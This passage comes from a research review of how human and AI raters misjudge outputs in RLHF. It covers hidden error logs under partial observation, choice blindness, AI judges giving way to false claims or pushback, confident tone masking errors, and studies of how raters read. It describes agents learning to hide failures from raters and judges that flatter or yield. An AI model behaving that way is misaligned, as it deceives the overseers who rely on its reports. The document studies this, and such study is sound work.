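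When p = 0.5, hiding failures looks worth 2 to raters, but its true value is 0.5. They overestimate the successes by 1 and the hidden failures by 2, for an average overestimate of 1.5, which is deceptive inflation.

More suspicion doesn't always help. If the installation works only 20% of the time, trying it with normal logging is worth 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−3) = −1.2, so the agent should skip it. But no value of p leads RLHF to that policy. Skipping always leaves the ambiguous empty log, whereas hiding errors leaves it only when the installation fails, so hiding looks better than skipping however suspicious the raters are. Once p rises above 0.75, normal logging looks better still, and RLHF selects it. With p at 0.9, skipping looks worth −3.6, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail and lets the rater see the errors. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true value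 by 1.2.

In Lang and colleagues' version, the agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. A hidden failure is worth r less than a visible one. When the installation is likely enough to work, hiding failures scores better if p is below 5 / (5 + r), which is 83% when r = 1 and 50% when r = 5. The more raters dislike concealment, the less suspicion they need to deter it, because an empty log looks worse to them.

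The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of simulated raters, varying p and r, and the agent changed its behaviour exactly where the formula predicted. In a second example, an agent installing the software library NumPy can print a long log that the rater would rather not see, and it does so if the rater is suspicious when no log appears. The formula correctly predicted the agent's behaviour in all but four of the settings they tried. Because the simulated raters were designed to obey the theory's assumptions, these runs test the algebra but not how people behave.

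A proof can't establish the value of p for real raters. The theorem describes what must happen if RLHF selects a worse policy, but not how often RLHF does so or how much value is lost. In the illustrative case with even odds, p = 0.74 and p = 0.76 lead to opposite behaviour. The experiments on visible gaps give some reason to expect a low p, since an empty log has no mark where an error message would have been, but applying their results to raters is a guess. The theorem also applies to a policy that fully maximises J_obs, whereas real training stops short of that and usually penalises departures from the original model.

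Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J if the rater knows the agent's policy, understands the environment and reasons perfectly from both. If the agent always hid errors, this rater would treat every empty log as a failure and value every success message at 5, so they would value hiding at 0.5, its true value. They wouldn't need to see the log, since they could work out the policy's average return without it. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic, and real raters would struggle to learn an agent's policy from logs that don't show when it hides errors.

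Raters also can't always fix the problem by answering differently. In another of the paper's examples, two actions look identical when they work, but the better one occasionally fails in a way that raters can see. Whatever rule the raters use, they can't reward the better action more when the two look the same. RLHF therefore selects the worse action, which never visibly fails, or avoids both.

### What ratings reveal when the rater's beliefs are known

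Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it uses the wrong model of the rater. Suppose instead that a learning system knew B exactly and looked for returns that would explain the ratings given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that several different sets of returns may fit equally well, even with unlimited comparisons:

inferred G = true G + G′ + a constant

Here G′ is any change to the returns that leaves V(o) the same for every observation and that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The paper calls the set of all such changes the ambiguity. G′ can completely change which policy is best, while the constant has no effect on it.

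In the illustrative installation, the success message is the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater now believes that 10% of success messages come from runs with suppressed errors. They value the message at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9. Returns of 5 for a normal success and 14 for a success with errors suppressed would also average 5.9, so the ratings can't rule them out. A learning system that settled on those returns would train the agent to suppress errors, even if it modeled the rater perfectly.

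In other cases the system can resolve the ambiguity, because a return is the sum of the rewards for the states in a trajectory, and a state that occurs in a trajectory with an ambiguous log may also occur in trajectories with clear ones. In the NumPy example, a silent log can come from either a successful installation with normal logging or a skipped installation. The system can work out the value of skipping from other logs. If skipping is worth 0, and a rater who gives success a 40% chance values the silent log at 2.4, then success must be worth 6.

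Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four settings of their two examples, again with simulated raters.

| Task | Rater's belief | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% chance that silence hides a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% chance that silence hides a failure | Tries to install CUDA with normal logging | Stops after the drivers (best) |
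| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% chance that silence means success | Skips NumPy | Installs with normal logging (best) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% chance that silence means success | Installs with a long log | Installs with normal logging (best) |

Modelling the rater's belief gave the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF did so in none. The ambiguity explains the failure in the first row. The second row is also ambiguous according to the theory, and the researchers attribute the success there to luck, so only the two NumPy cases really support the method. In all three successes, raters underestimated the policy the method found, by as much as 5.4 in the CUDA case.

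If there is no ambiguity about which returns fit the ratings, small errors in the beliefs attributed to the rater cause only small errors in the inferred returns. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly shows that when the learning system is itself mistaken about what happened, its belief error adds a term to the error in the learned reward, separate from the usual error from limited data. Ambiguity is more dangerous, and Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some of the returns that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than maximising J_obs.

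A more basic difficulty is that raters' beliefs differ, and nobody forms a belief about the entire state of a computer, let alone a sequence of such states. Li and colleagues object that the beliefs researchers specify by hand for toy examples don't carry over to the free-form interactions of real agents.

### Beliefs about features

A rater looking at a program is more likely to wonder whether it works and whether it is safe than to imagine every step of its execution. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore replace beliefs about whole trajectories with beliefs about features, the properties of an outcome that matter to the rater. One function gives the outcome's actual features, and another gives the features the rater believes it has. The rater's values are defined over features, so the same values apply to both sets.

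In one of their examples, a rater fails to detect a security vulnerability in code. Suppose a working program is worth 10 and a vulnerability subtracts 15. Raters notice vulnerabilities in short programs but miss them in long ones, so they value a short, vulnerable program at −5 and a long, vulnerable one at 10. Under standard RLHF, the learned reward would include no penalty for vulnerabilities in long programs.

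A system that knew what the raters believed about each program could do better. It could learn from the short programs that raters value a program 15 less when they believe it has a vulnerability. If it could detect the vulnerabilities in long programs itself, it could apply the same penalty and arrive at −5. The raters' mistakes do no harm here because the system uses the ratings to learn how much raters care about vulnerabilities, and checks the code separately. Even false alarms would help, because those ratings would still reveal how much raters mind vulnerabilities.

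This works only if the raters' beliefs vary enough. If no rater believed a program was vulnerable, the ratings would contain no information about the penalty, and the ambiguity would remain. The ambiguity disappears when the ratings determine the value of every feature, or combination of features, that distinguishes the possible outcomes.

Lang and Forré also relax the requirement to know the raters' features exactly. A learning system can use a different and richer set, as long as a single translation turns its description of the outcome into the true features and its description of the rater's belief into the believed ones. They call this belief model covering. Standard RLHF does not meet this condition because it uses one description for both. Lang and Forré write that it assumes the belief matches the outcome and "hopes for the best". They see the same problem in weak-to-strong generalization,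 in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels, when developers use it without additional techniques. It relies on the strong model's built-in tendencies to lead it to the intended values anyway.

In practice, Lang and Forré propose adapting a large pretrained model so that its internal representations mimic what raters believe. That would answer part of Li and colleagues' objection, since nobody would have to write the beliefs down by hand. But Lang and Forré present the idea as preliminary and have not tested it. Developers would need a way to check that the representations match real raters' beliefs, which are no easier to observe than the outcomes that raters miss.

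### Asking the system what happened

Lang and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid modelling the rater. Developers could pay for a few ratings based on full observation and combine them with many cheap ones based on partial observation. Or raters could question the AI system about whatever they can't see, then use its answers when rating its work.

The second idea runs into a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. An AI system may have information about an outcome that the rater lacks, such as whether an installation failed, and the problem is how to train it to report that information truthfully. When raters can't check an answer, they give a true report the same rating as a false one that matches what they already believe. Training on those ratings doesn't favor true reports over such false ones, so raters can form a false picture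 of the outcome from the system's answers, as they could from logs.

Modelling the rater requires knowing B, the rater's beliefs, while questioning the system requires access to the machine's beliefs and a translation of its internal concepts into ones that people use. In 2024, Lang and colleagues described this problem as unsolved.

### Raters with a wrong model of the environment

A rater can see everything the agent did and still misjudge it, because the value of an action often depends on what happens next. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes this kind of error from errors caused by partial observation, which Lang and colleagues study. Lang and colleagues' analysis covers only events up to the end of the interaction, but a user who rates advice about a purchase before the item arrives has to predict how the purchase will turn out.

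Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities. One of their examples is a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a long road away from it. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. If the car turns out to be less capable, that preference may lead it to drive off the cliff. A rater who underestimates the car sends it down the long road unnecessarily.

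Dandekar and colleagues change the choice rule so that the rater compares how much better or worse each action is than the agent's usual behaviour, instead of the total reward in a clip. The rater assumes that the agent will afterwards act as the rater expects. In this theory, the ideal rater has an accurate idea of what the agent will be able to do after training. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on how much a mistaken belief can reduce performance, and in their simulations raters often did worse when they assumed a perfect agent. In an experiment with people, changing what participants believed about an agent's abilities shifted their preferences by a statistically significant amount.

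Beliefs about the environment can affect ratings in the same way. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this in a randomised trial with 211 people, most of them students (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*). Participants helped plan routes for a character, Elfie, who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The maps showed either dry grass or ice. The researchers then told half the participants that the ground was stable and half that it was slippery and sloped towards the edges. All participants had the same goal, and none of them saw Elfie walk.

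Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route close to the edge. They then gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging a planned route into a new position, and placing obstacles that forced a new plan. The researchers scored the feedback by how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

The instructions changed perceived danger by 1.3 standard deviations on grass and 0.9 on ice. Participants who saw more danger gave feedback that favoured more cautious routes. Shaheen and colleagues estimate that, by changing perceived danger, the instructions shifted the feedback by 0.59 standard deviations on grass and 0.33 on ice. They found no evidence that the effect differed between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not remove it.

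The randomisation gives good evidence that describing the environment differently changes people's feedback when their goal stays the same. The evidence that it does so by changing their beliefs is weaker, because the instructions also had a direct effect of 0.48 standard deviations on grass and 0.66 on ice that the danger ratings did not account for. A single five-point question may have measured belief too crudely, or some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, although the researchers worded the instructions as facts about the ground to discourage this.

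A learning system that ignores such beliefs can mistake them for values. If raters avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is slippery, the system may learn that they prefer the longer route. Shaheen and colleagues cite earlier work by Gong and Zhang in which ignoring biased beliefs could lead a system to infer the opposite of what people wanted. As with the ambiguity, more comparisons of the same kind may not help, because a rater who fears the edge and one who dislikes it can give identical answers.

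The trial used a simple grid and told people outright that the ground was safe or dangerous, and real misunderstandings are likely to be subtler. Its results are in standard deviations, which can't be converted into lost return for a trained agent. Watching Elfie walk might have corrected some of the false beliefs, but Shaheen and colleagues doubt that it always would, because a cautious rater may keep the agent away from the edge and never learn that the edge was safe.

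## Controlled experiments with raters of text

Researchers in the Elfie trial told participants what the ground was like, but people who rate text have to work out for themselves what an answer claims and whether it is true. Researchers have tested how firmly raters hold to their choices, and whether a confident tone, extra length or a tidy layout leads them to miss errors.

### Choice blindness in raters

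Petter Johansson and colleagues demonstrated choice blindness in 2005 with photographs of faces. Participants chose between two faces. The researchers then secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. In a later experiment on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

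Wu applied the method to preference pairs. He recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave each of them 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from a public Anthropic dataset. Participants read the conversation so far, saw both answers side by side and picked the better one. On half of the trials, Wu then showed them a single answer on a second page, told them it was the one they had picked, and asked for a written reason. On four of those ten trials, he showed them the answer they had rejected.

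Participants pointed out the swap on 18 of the 200 trials, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never did so.

One of the conversations was about why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose an answer explaining that people had associated Venus, bright in the morning sky, with the Devil, and that the association may have passed to Lucifer. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun, but didn't explain how the name came about. The participant accepted this answer as their own choice and praised it for being "specific and accurate", citing the line about the brightest object, which appeared only in the answer they had just rejected.

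Of the justifications Wu sorted with the help of AI raters, 42 drew on the swapped text, 69 drew on the answer the participant had originally chosen, and 71, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to trace to either. So when participants missed the swap but gave a specific reason, the reason matched their original choice 62% of the time. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory. The participants whose reasons matched may also have missed the swap because they wrote from memory of their original choice without reading the second page.

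The experiment tests whether raters notice when someone replaces their choice, and where their stated reasons come from. It shows that many raters don't retain what they chose, and why, well enough to object to the replacement. It doesn't show that their original choices misjudged the text. The 91% is not an error rate for preference labels, because the software recorded the original choices before the swap and ordinary rating platforms don't swap answers. The result does weaken one check on data quality, asking raters to explain their choices, because raters can give a fluent, specific explanation for an answer they rejected.

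Many of the choices were probably close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. A person who barely prefers one answer has little to remember. This fits Ghafouri and colleagues' view that many raters have no firm preference to report.

Two features of the design may have raised the number of missed swaps. The second page showed only one answer, without an A or B label, so participants could not compare it with the other, whereas professional platforms often keep both in view. Wu also counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly wrote that the answer was not their choice. In a questionnaire afterwards, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had never objected described what had happened. Wu cites pupil measurements by Grassi and colleagues (2025) suggesting that some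 people in choice-blindness experiments register the change without reporting it. He argues that silent awareness makes no difference to a platform that records only labels. It does matter for what raters believe, because a rater who noticed the swap and said nothing had an accurate picture of what was on the screen.

### Whether AI judges avoid the problem

An AI judge can keep a transcript of its earlier choice, so it has less to remember. Wu tested fifteen language models from eight providers on 200 pairs of answers. Each model picked an answer and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly thanked the model for preferring the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%.

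Some of this success came from the models having their first-turn reasons in the transcript. When Wu had them state only "A" or "B" in that turn, four of them accepted significantly more false claims. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest rise, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all the false claims, apparently by going back to the original answers, so DeepSeek-R1's rate is not typical of AI judges.

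The same models readily switched their choice when someone disagreed with them. In another condition, Wu described their choice correctly but told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with usable data, the median switching rate was 91%. Nobody would normally argue with the judge in an automated pipeline, but the text it judges can be ingratiating. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) gave AI judges pairs of answers in which one agreed excessively with the user. The judges preferred that answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

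An AI judge's explanation is also weak evidence of why it chose as it did. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which random sampling determined a model's choice, which researchers then put into the conversation. The model's later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations were consistent with the choice too. Kumaran and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when researchers displayed it as the model's own. When they attributed the answer to another model, the model being tested changed its mind in 33% of cases, about as often as when it saw no earlier answer (31%).

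Replacing human raters with model judges therefore removes much of the forgetting but adds a strong tendency to agree. All fifteen of Wu's models predate the leading models of late 2026, and newer judges may show less of both problems.

### Assertive answers and missed errors

Choice blindness concerns what happens after a rating. To test whether raters misjudge the text itself, researchers need to know independently which answers are wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), for example, participants who didn't know the source judged inaccurate AI answers to be about as valid as doctors' answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared answers with different tones by giving language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. The models summarised news articles, described products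 and answered how-to questions. One group of raters scored overall quality. Another marked each answer for specific faults, including factual errors, and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

| Hidden instruction | Answers that raters marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers found factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
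| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone of the answers grew more assertive, raters marked fewer errors, while the researchers found more. When answers were written without instructions about tone, raters marked errors in about a fifth as many as the researchers did. The ratio was less than a tenth for authoritative answers and more than half for cautious ones. These ratios aren't detection rates, since raters may have marked errors in some correct answers.

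These figures are rough because the 300 answers were split among five styles, so each figure comes from about 60 answers or fewer. The gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is a difference of two answers. It is safer to say that authoritative answers were about as error-prone as ordinary ones, while raters marked half as many errors in them. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their own checks are not entirely free of bias. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

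Raters may also have used the box for factual errors to express general dislike. Hosking and colleagues included some answers written for a different request. These were off topic but no more likely to be false, yet raters marked them as factually wrong more often. Raters could mark errors in a hesitant answer in the same way, without having formed a belief about any particular fact.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured belief directly by having 301 participants read a question and a model's answer, then state the probability that the answer was correct. In the main experiment on style, each answer came in one of nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants could not look anything up, and most lacked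 the expertise to judge answers to the harder questions.

More confident wording and longer explanations each made participants more likely to believe an answer. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, compared with 9 words for a bare statement of confidence. Participants were not reliably better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations than with none. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a participant gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. It was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

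A rater can reasonably trust a confidently worded answer more if the model hedges when it is likely to be wrong. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the trials in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they had been with the models' default explanations.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports that language models often sound certain when they are wrong. Three models answered multiple-choice questions in five languages and expressed a level of certainty. GPT-4o was wrong in 15% of the answers it worded most strongly, and two Llama models were wrong in 39% and 49% of theirs. The Llama models were about as accurate when they hedged. In a second experiment, bilingual participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening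 words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and decided whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. They relied on confident openings at high rates in every language. They were also more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English equivalent, so equivalent wording can lead to different errors in different groups of raters. The design exaggerates the importance of wording because participants had nothing else by which to judge the reply.

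### Formatting, warmth and clarifying questions

Evidence on other features of style is more mixed. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature by majority vote. On average, the presence of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with those of a reward model (+0.36), although that model had learned from preference data. Lists were an exception, since people and reward models favored them to a similar degree.

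This goes against the idea that padding and jargon reliably win over human raters. But most participants had to justify each choice in detail, which may have made them read more carefully than usual. The rewriting was also meant to preserve the answers' substance, so the experiment measures only whether people like padding and doesn't test whether it hides errors from them. Readers can be more inclined to believe a long explanation even if they find it tedious.

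Warmth can even make an AI assistant less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, gave 407 people a fictional plan for flood barriers and an expert recommendation to set aside a budget for its risks. An AI assistant then argued against the experts. It used the same arguments with everyone, but with some participants it added greetings, praise and emojis, explained its points in terms of their job or hobbies, or did both. Warmth and tailoring each reduced the assistant's persuasiveness. Combining them restored some of it, but the plain assistant was still the most persuasive. None of these changes detectably affected participants' final decisions about the budget. The arguments were opinions with no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether warmth leads people to miss mistakes.

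*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that writing an AI system's explanations in a persuasive or story-like style did not substantially change how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

An assistant's behavior before it answers can matter more. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 participants asked an assistant for help with everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock that someone could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences. Two of the three answers each participant received broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on screen throughout.

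Participants the assistant had questioned accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also accepted more of the correct answers (76% against 61%) and spent less time on review, averaging 55 seconds instead of 81. Their acceptance rose by about as much for faulty answers as for correct ones, so the questions did not make them better at telling the two apart.

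Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. The assistant tailored its answer to participants' replies, while the other group received randomly chosen options, and a person might put up with a late delivery to get the kind of lock they want. Tailoring also complicates a comparison within the questioned group. These participants named the error 23% of the time when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 37% of the time when it concerned another topic. They may have overlooked errors on the topics they were asked about more often, or they may have minded them less because that part of the answer suited them.

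### Telling a taste from a false belief

Defenders of human ratings can reply that raters value clarity and confidence, since a direct answer is easier to act on and a list is easier to scan. If that is why raters choose such answers, a reward model that learns to favour them has learned something people want. But if raters choose them because they wrongly think the content is true, they would change their minds on learning the facts. An ordinary preference label doesn't distinguish these two reasons. Hosking and colleagues found a strong correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, but this doesn't distinguish them either. Raters might like assertive answers or trust them too much, or better answers might also sound more assured.

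The reply is plausible for lists, and nothing in these experiments shows that lists make people believe falsehoods. It is weaker for confidence and length, because both raised participants' estimates when Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely an answer was to be correct, not how much they liked it.

Zheng and colleagues came close to separating the two explanations by asking participants at the end whether they had noticed each planted error. Participants had accepted 24% of the faulty paragraphs when they reported noticing the error and 92% when they reported noticing nothing. Accepting a paragraph despite noticing the error looks like tolerance for a known fault, while most of the other acceptances apparently came from people who thought the paragraph met the requirements. However, these reports depend on memory, and participants gave them only after the researchers had explained each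 error, so some may have claimed to have noticed errors they had missed.

A better method is to reveal the truth and ask for the rating again. Warren, Eser and colleagues did this with 5,151 people in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Participants saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions showed a confidence level or information about sources, and others showed neither. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated it again.

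The displays of confidence and sources had small effects on the first ratings, and these effects disappeared once participants knew whether the answer was correct. If people had liked the displays for their own sake, some of the effect should have remained. This suggests the displays worked mainly by changing what people believed. However, a slight preference for them could be hard to detect once people are reacting to learning whether an answer is correct. Warren and colleagues also mostly tested labels attached to an answer, and the answer's tone may affect ratings differently.

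The same method would work for preference pairs. Suppose raters choose between a correct answer and a wrong one. The wrong answer is worded plainly for half of them and confidently for the rest, and the researchers reveal the error to half of each group before they choose. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Wording of the wrong answer | Raters who choose it without knowing of the error | Raters who choose it knowing of the error |
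|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 10% |
| Confident | 60% | 15% |

Confident wording increases raters' support for the wrong answer by 20 percentage points when they don't know about the error, but by only 5 when they do. The 5 points reflect a preference for confident text that remains even when raters know the answer is wrong. The other 15 depend on their not knowing.

Even with this comparison, researchers could mistake a taste for a false belief. Some raters may like a confident tone only in answers they think are true, and revealing the error would remove that preference too. Researchers could check for this by adding pairs of answers that raters know are correct and that differ only in tone. Any preference for the confident version would then have to be a matter of taste.

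## Records of how raters read, and patterns in existing preference data

Experiments like these change what raters see or know and compare the resulting ratings. They rarely record which parts of an answer a rater read. A few researchers have recorded this, and others have searched existing preference data for signs of what raters respond to and how stable their judgements are.

There are two main ways to record reading. An eye tracker follows a person's gaze with a camera, and software matches each fixation, a brief pause of the eye, to the nearest word. The equipment is costly and usually has to be used in a laboratory. The cheaper method blurs the text on the screen except for a small area around the mouse pointer. Researchers use the time the pointer rests on a word to estimate how long the person looked at it. Psychologists have found that this method detects skipped words and backward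 jumps much as eye tracking does, though mostly with texts of one or two sentences.

### How much of an answer raters read

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) used blurred text to record how people read 1,000 preference pairs. The pairs in the resulting dataset, PreferRead, came from a public Anthropic dataset of conversations judged for helpfulness. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific and gave each of them ten pairs, which produced three ratings per pair. The prompt and both answers together averaged about 350 words. The researchers asked raters to read as normally as possible, but carefully.

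Raters rested the pointer on about 55% of the words in the answers and 59% of those in the prompt. They read some of the other words too, but the software ignored stops shorter than 0.16 seconds, and readers pass quickly over words like "a" and "the". Raters skipped few words at the start of an answer and more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. On average, they skipped 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one.

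De Langis and colleagues suggest that raters often recognise the weaker answer early and stop reading it. If so, skipping the rest does little harm to the label. But the recordings also fit another explanation, that raters stop early out of haste or boredom and reject the answer because they missed what the rest of it offered. In that case, the label depends on where they stopped.

Raters re-read part of the text in 54% of trials. They returned to the answer they eventually chose in 38% of trials, to the prompt in 26% and to the rejected answer in 25%. Among those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, apparently as a final check. This final check gives raters another chance to notice faults in the answer they favour, but not strengths they missed in the other one. Since raters usually did not return to the prompt, they mostly compared the answers with the request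 as they remembered it.

Raters who read less did not disagree more. Those who agreed with each other had covered 58% of the words and those who disagreed 57%, a difference well within chance. De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm the quality of ratings. But raters can agree because they share an error, as they did with the robot hand. If an answer about a medicine ends with a dangerous dose, three raters who all stop before the last line may agree more than three who read the dose and weigh it differently. PreferRead compares raters' judgments with one another and with the dataset's original labels, which they matched 59% of the time, but doesn't check them against the facts.

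Raters skip text most often at the ends of answers, so they will tend to miss the same text. But they often dwelt on different words. Of the words that at least one of two raters dwelt on, both dwelt on only 13% to 16%.

Raters who re-read a section agreed with others more often, while those who switched back and forth between the two answers agreed less often. Raters who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Slow reading and repeated switching probably indicate that the comparison was close rather than that the rater was careless.

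The blur itself may change how people read, since they must move their hand to reveal each word. In a pilot survey, some participants complained that it slowed them down, while others felt the small window helped them concentrate. Raters using an ordinary interface could therefore skip either more or less than PreferRead's participants did.

### Reading time and the eventual choice

Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eye movements of 24 people in a laboratory as they judged answers from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. For each prompt, the researchers picked the two answers that contrasted most. Participants read and rated one answer at a time, then chose between the two.

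The eye tracker recorded no fixation on about half of the words. Skilled readers usually skip closer to 30% on a first pass, but part of the gap may come from the equipment, because recorded gaze tends to drift onto neighbouring lines. Participants looked at each word of a rejected answer longer and more often than at each word of a preferred one, but the differences were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

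"Preferred" and "rejected" here are OpenAssistant's original labels, not the participants' own choices. So participants read more slowly when other people had ranked the text lower. Worse answers may take more effort to understand. The preferred answers were also longer, and people may spend less time per word on a long text. Word length can't explain the difference, since the preferred answers had longer words, which normally take more time to read.

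*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) linked how people read chatbot answers to which answers they chose. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, picked a topic they wanted to learn about and asked chatbots at least three questions. In 695 comparisons, two answers appeared side by side in boxes that scrolled if the text was long. The software recorded the mouse's position and estimated the worker's gaze from an ordinary webcam about ten times a second.

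On average, workers gave most of their attention to the early part of an answer, but some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and went back, and some barely read the answer. The researchers had already removed 24 of the 83 workers after checks that included how much text each worker had viewed, so unscreened raters may well read less.

Workers tended to prefer the answer that they had read further and for longer. Chang and colleagues tested how well such signals predicted the choice:

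| Information used for the prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% |
| Selected signals without the mouse | 61% |
| Selected signals without gaze | 63% |
| Selected signals from both | 64% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, and predictions from the text did little better, perhaps because the answers rarely contained errors that a newcomer to the topic could spot. The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful signals using all the data, including the comparisons they later used to test the predictions. When they used every signal, accuracy was 61%. Much of the mouse data's predictive value also comes from scrolling, which shows how far a person got through a long answer.

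As with PreferRead, these results don't settle whether people read further because they liked an answer or liked it because they had read further.

### What raters believed about the text they skipped

None of these researchers asked raters what they thought the skipped passages contained, and the recordings alone don't show whether a rater who stopped halfway formed any belief about the rest. The rater may have assumed that the rest was as sound as the beginning, which would be the kind of filling in that the laboratory experiments predict. Or the rater may have decided that nothing in the rest could change the choice, and formed no belief about it.

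Long looks are just as ambiguous. One PreferRead rater, comparing two answers about interesting flavourings for beef patties, lingered on a line in one of them claiming that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. The rater then chose that answer over one that suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The recording can't show whether the rater believed the claim, enjoyed it, or chose the answer despite it. Readers can also look at a word without noticing it, as Staub and colleagues found with repeated words.

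Researchers could plant a contradiction in the last paragraph of an answer, record which raters uncovered that paragraph, and then ask every rater whether the answer was consistent and how sure they were. Raters who never uncovered the paragraph but confidently called the answer consistent would have filled in the missing part. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each answer, but their purpose is to make raters finish reading.

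### Raters who contradict themselves

Ordinary preference data doesn't record how raters read, but it can show unstable judgements if the same person rates the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on a rater's consistency: repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the answers, and compare the rater's judgements on different items that involve the same value. They applied the first two to existing data from PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

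Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, two scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They attributed four cases to confusion or inattention. In one of these, a chatbot repeated the prompt word for word, and the rater scored the reply 1 on one occasion and 47 on another. The rater seems not to have read the reply properly when giving it 47.

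These categories depend on the researchers' view of which exchanges a person could plausibly have a preference about. The 44 cases also can't show how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

PluriHarms included only three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent in meaning. In 17% of 281 comparisons, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a preference that shifted with the wording, but the rater may have had a stable preference and misunderstood one of the prompts. The harmless-looking version asked how to maximise the reactor's power output, and a rater who took it for an engineering question would have reason to score it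 low.

To see whether inconsistency affects the labels that training would use, the researchers sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy. They then calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random set of the same rater's scores

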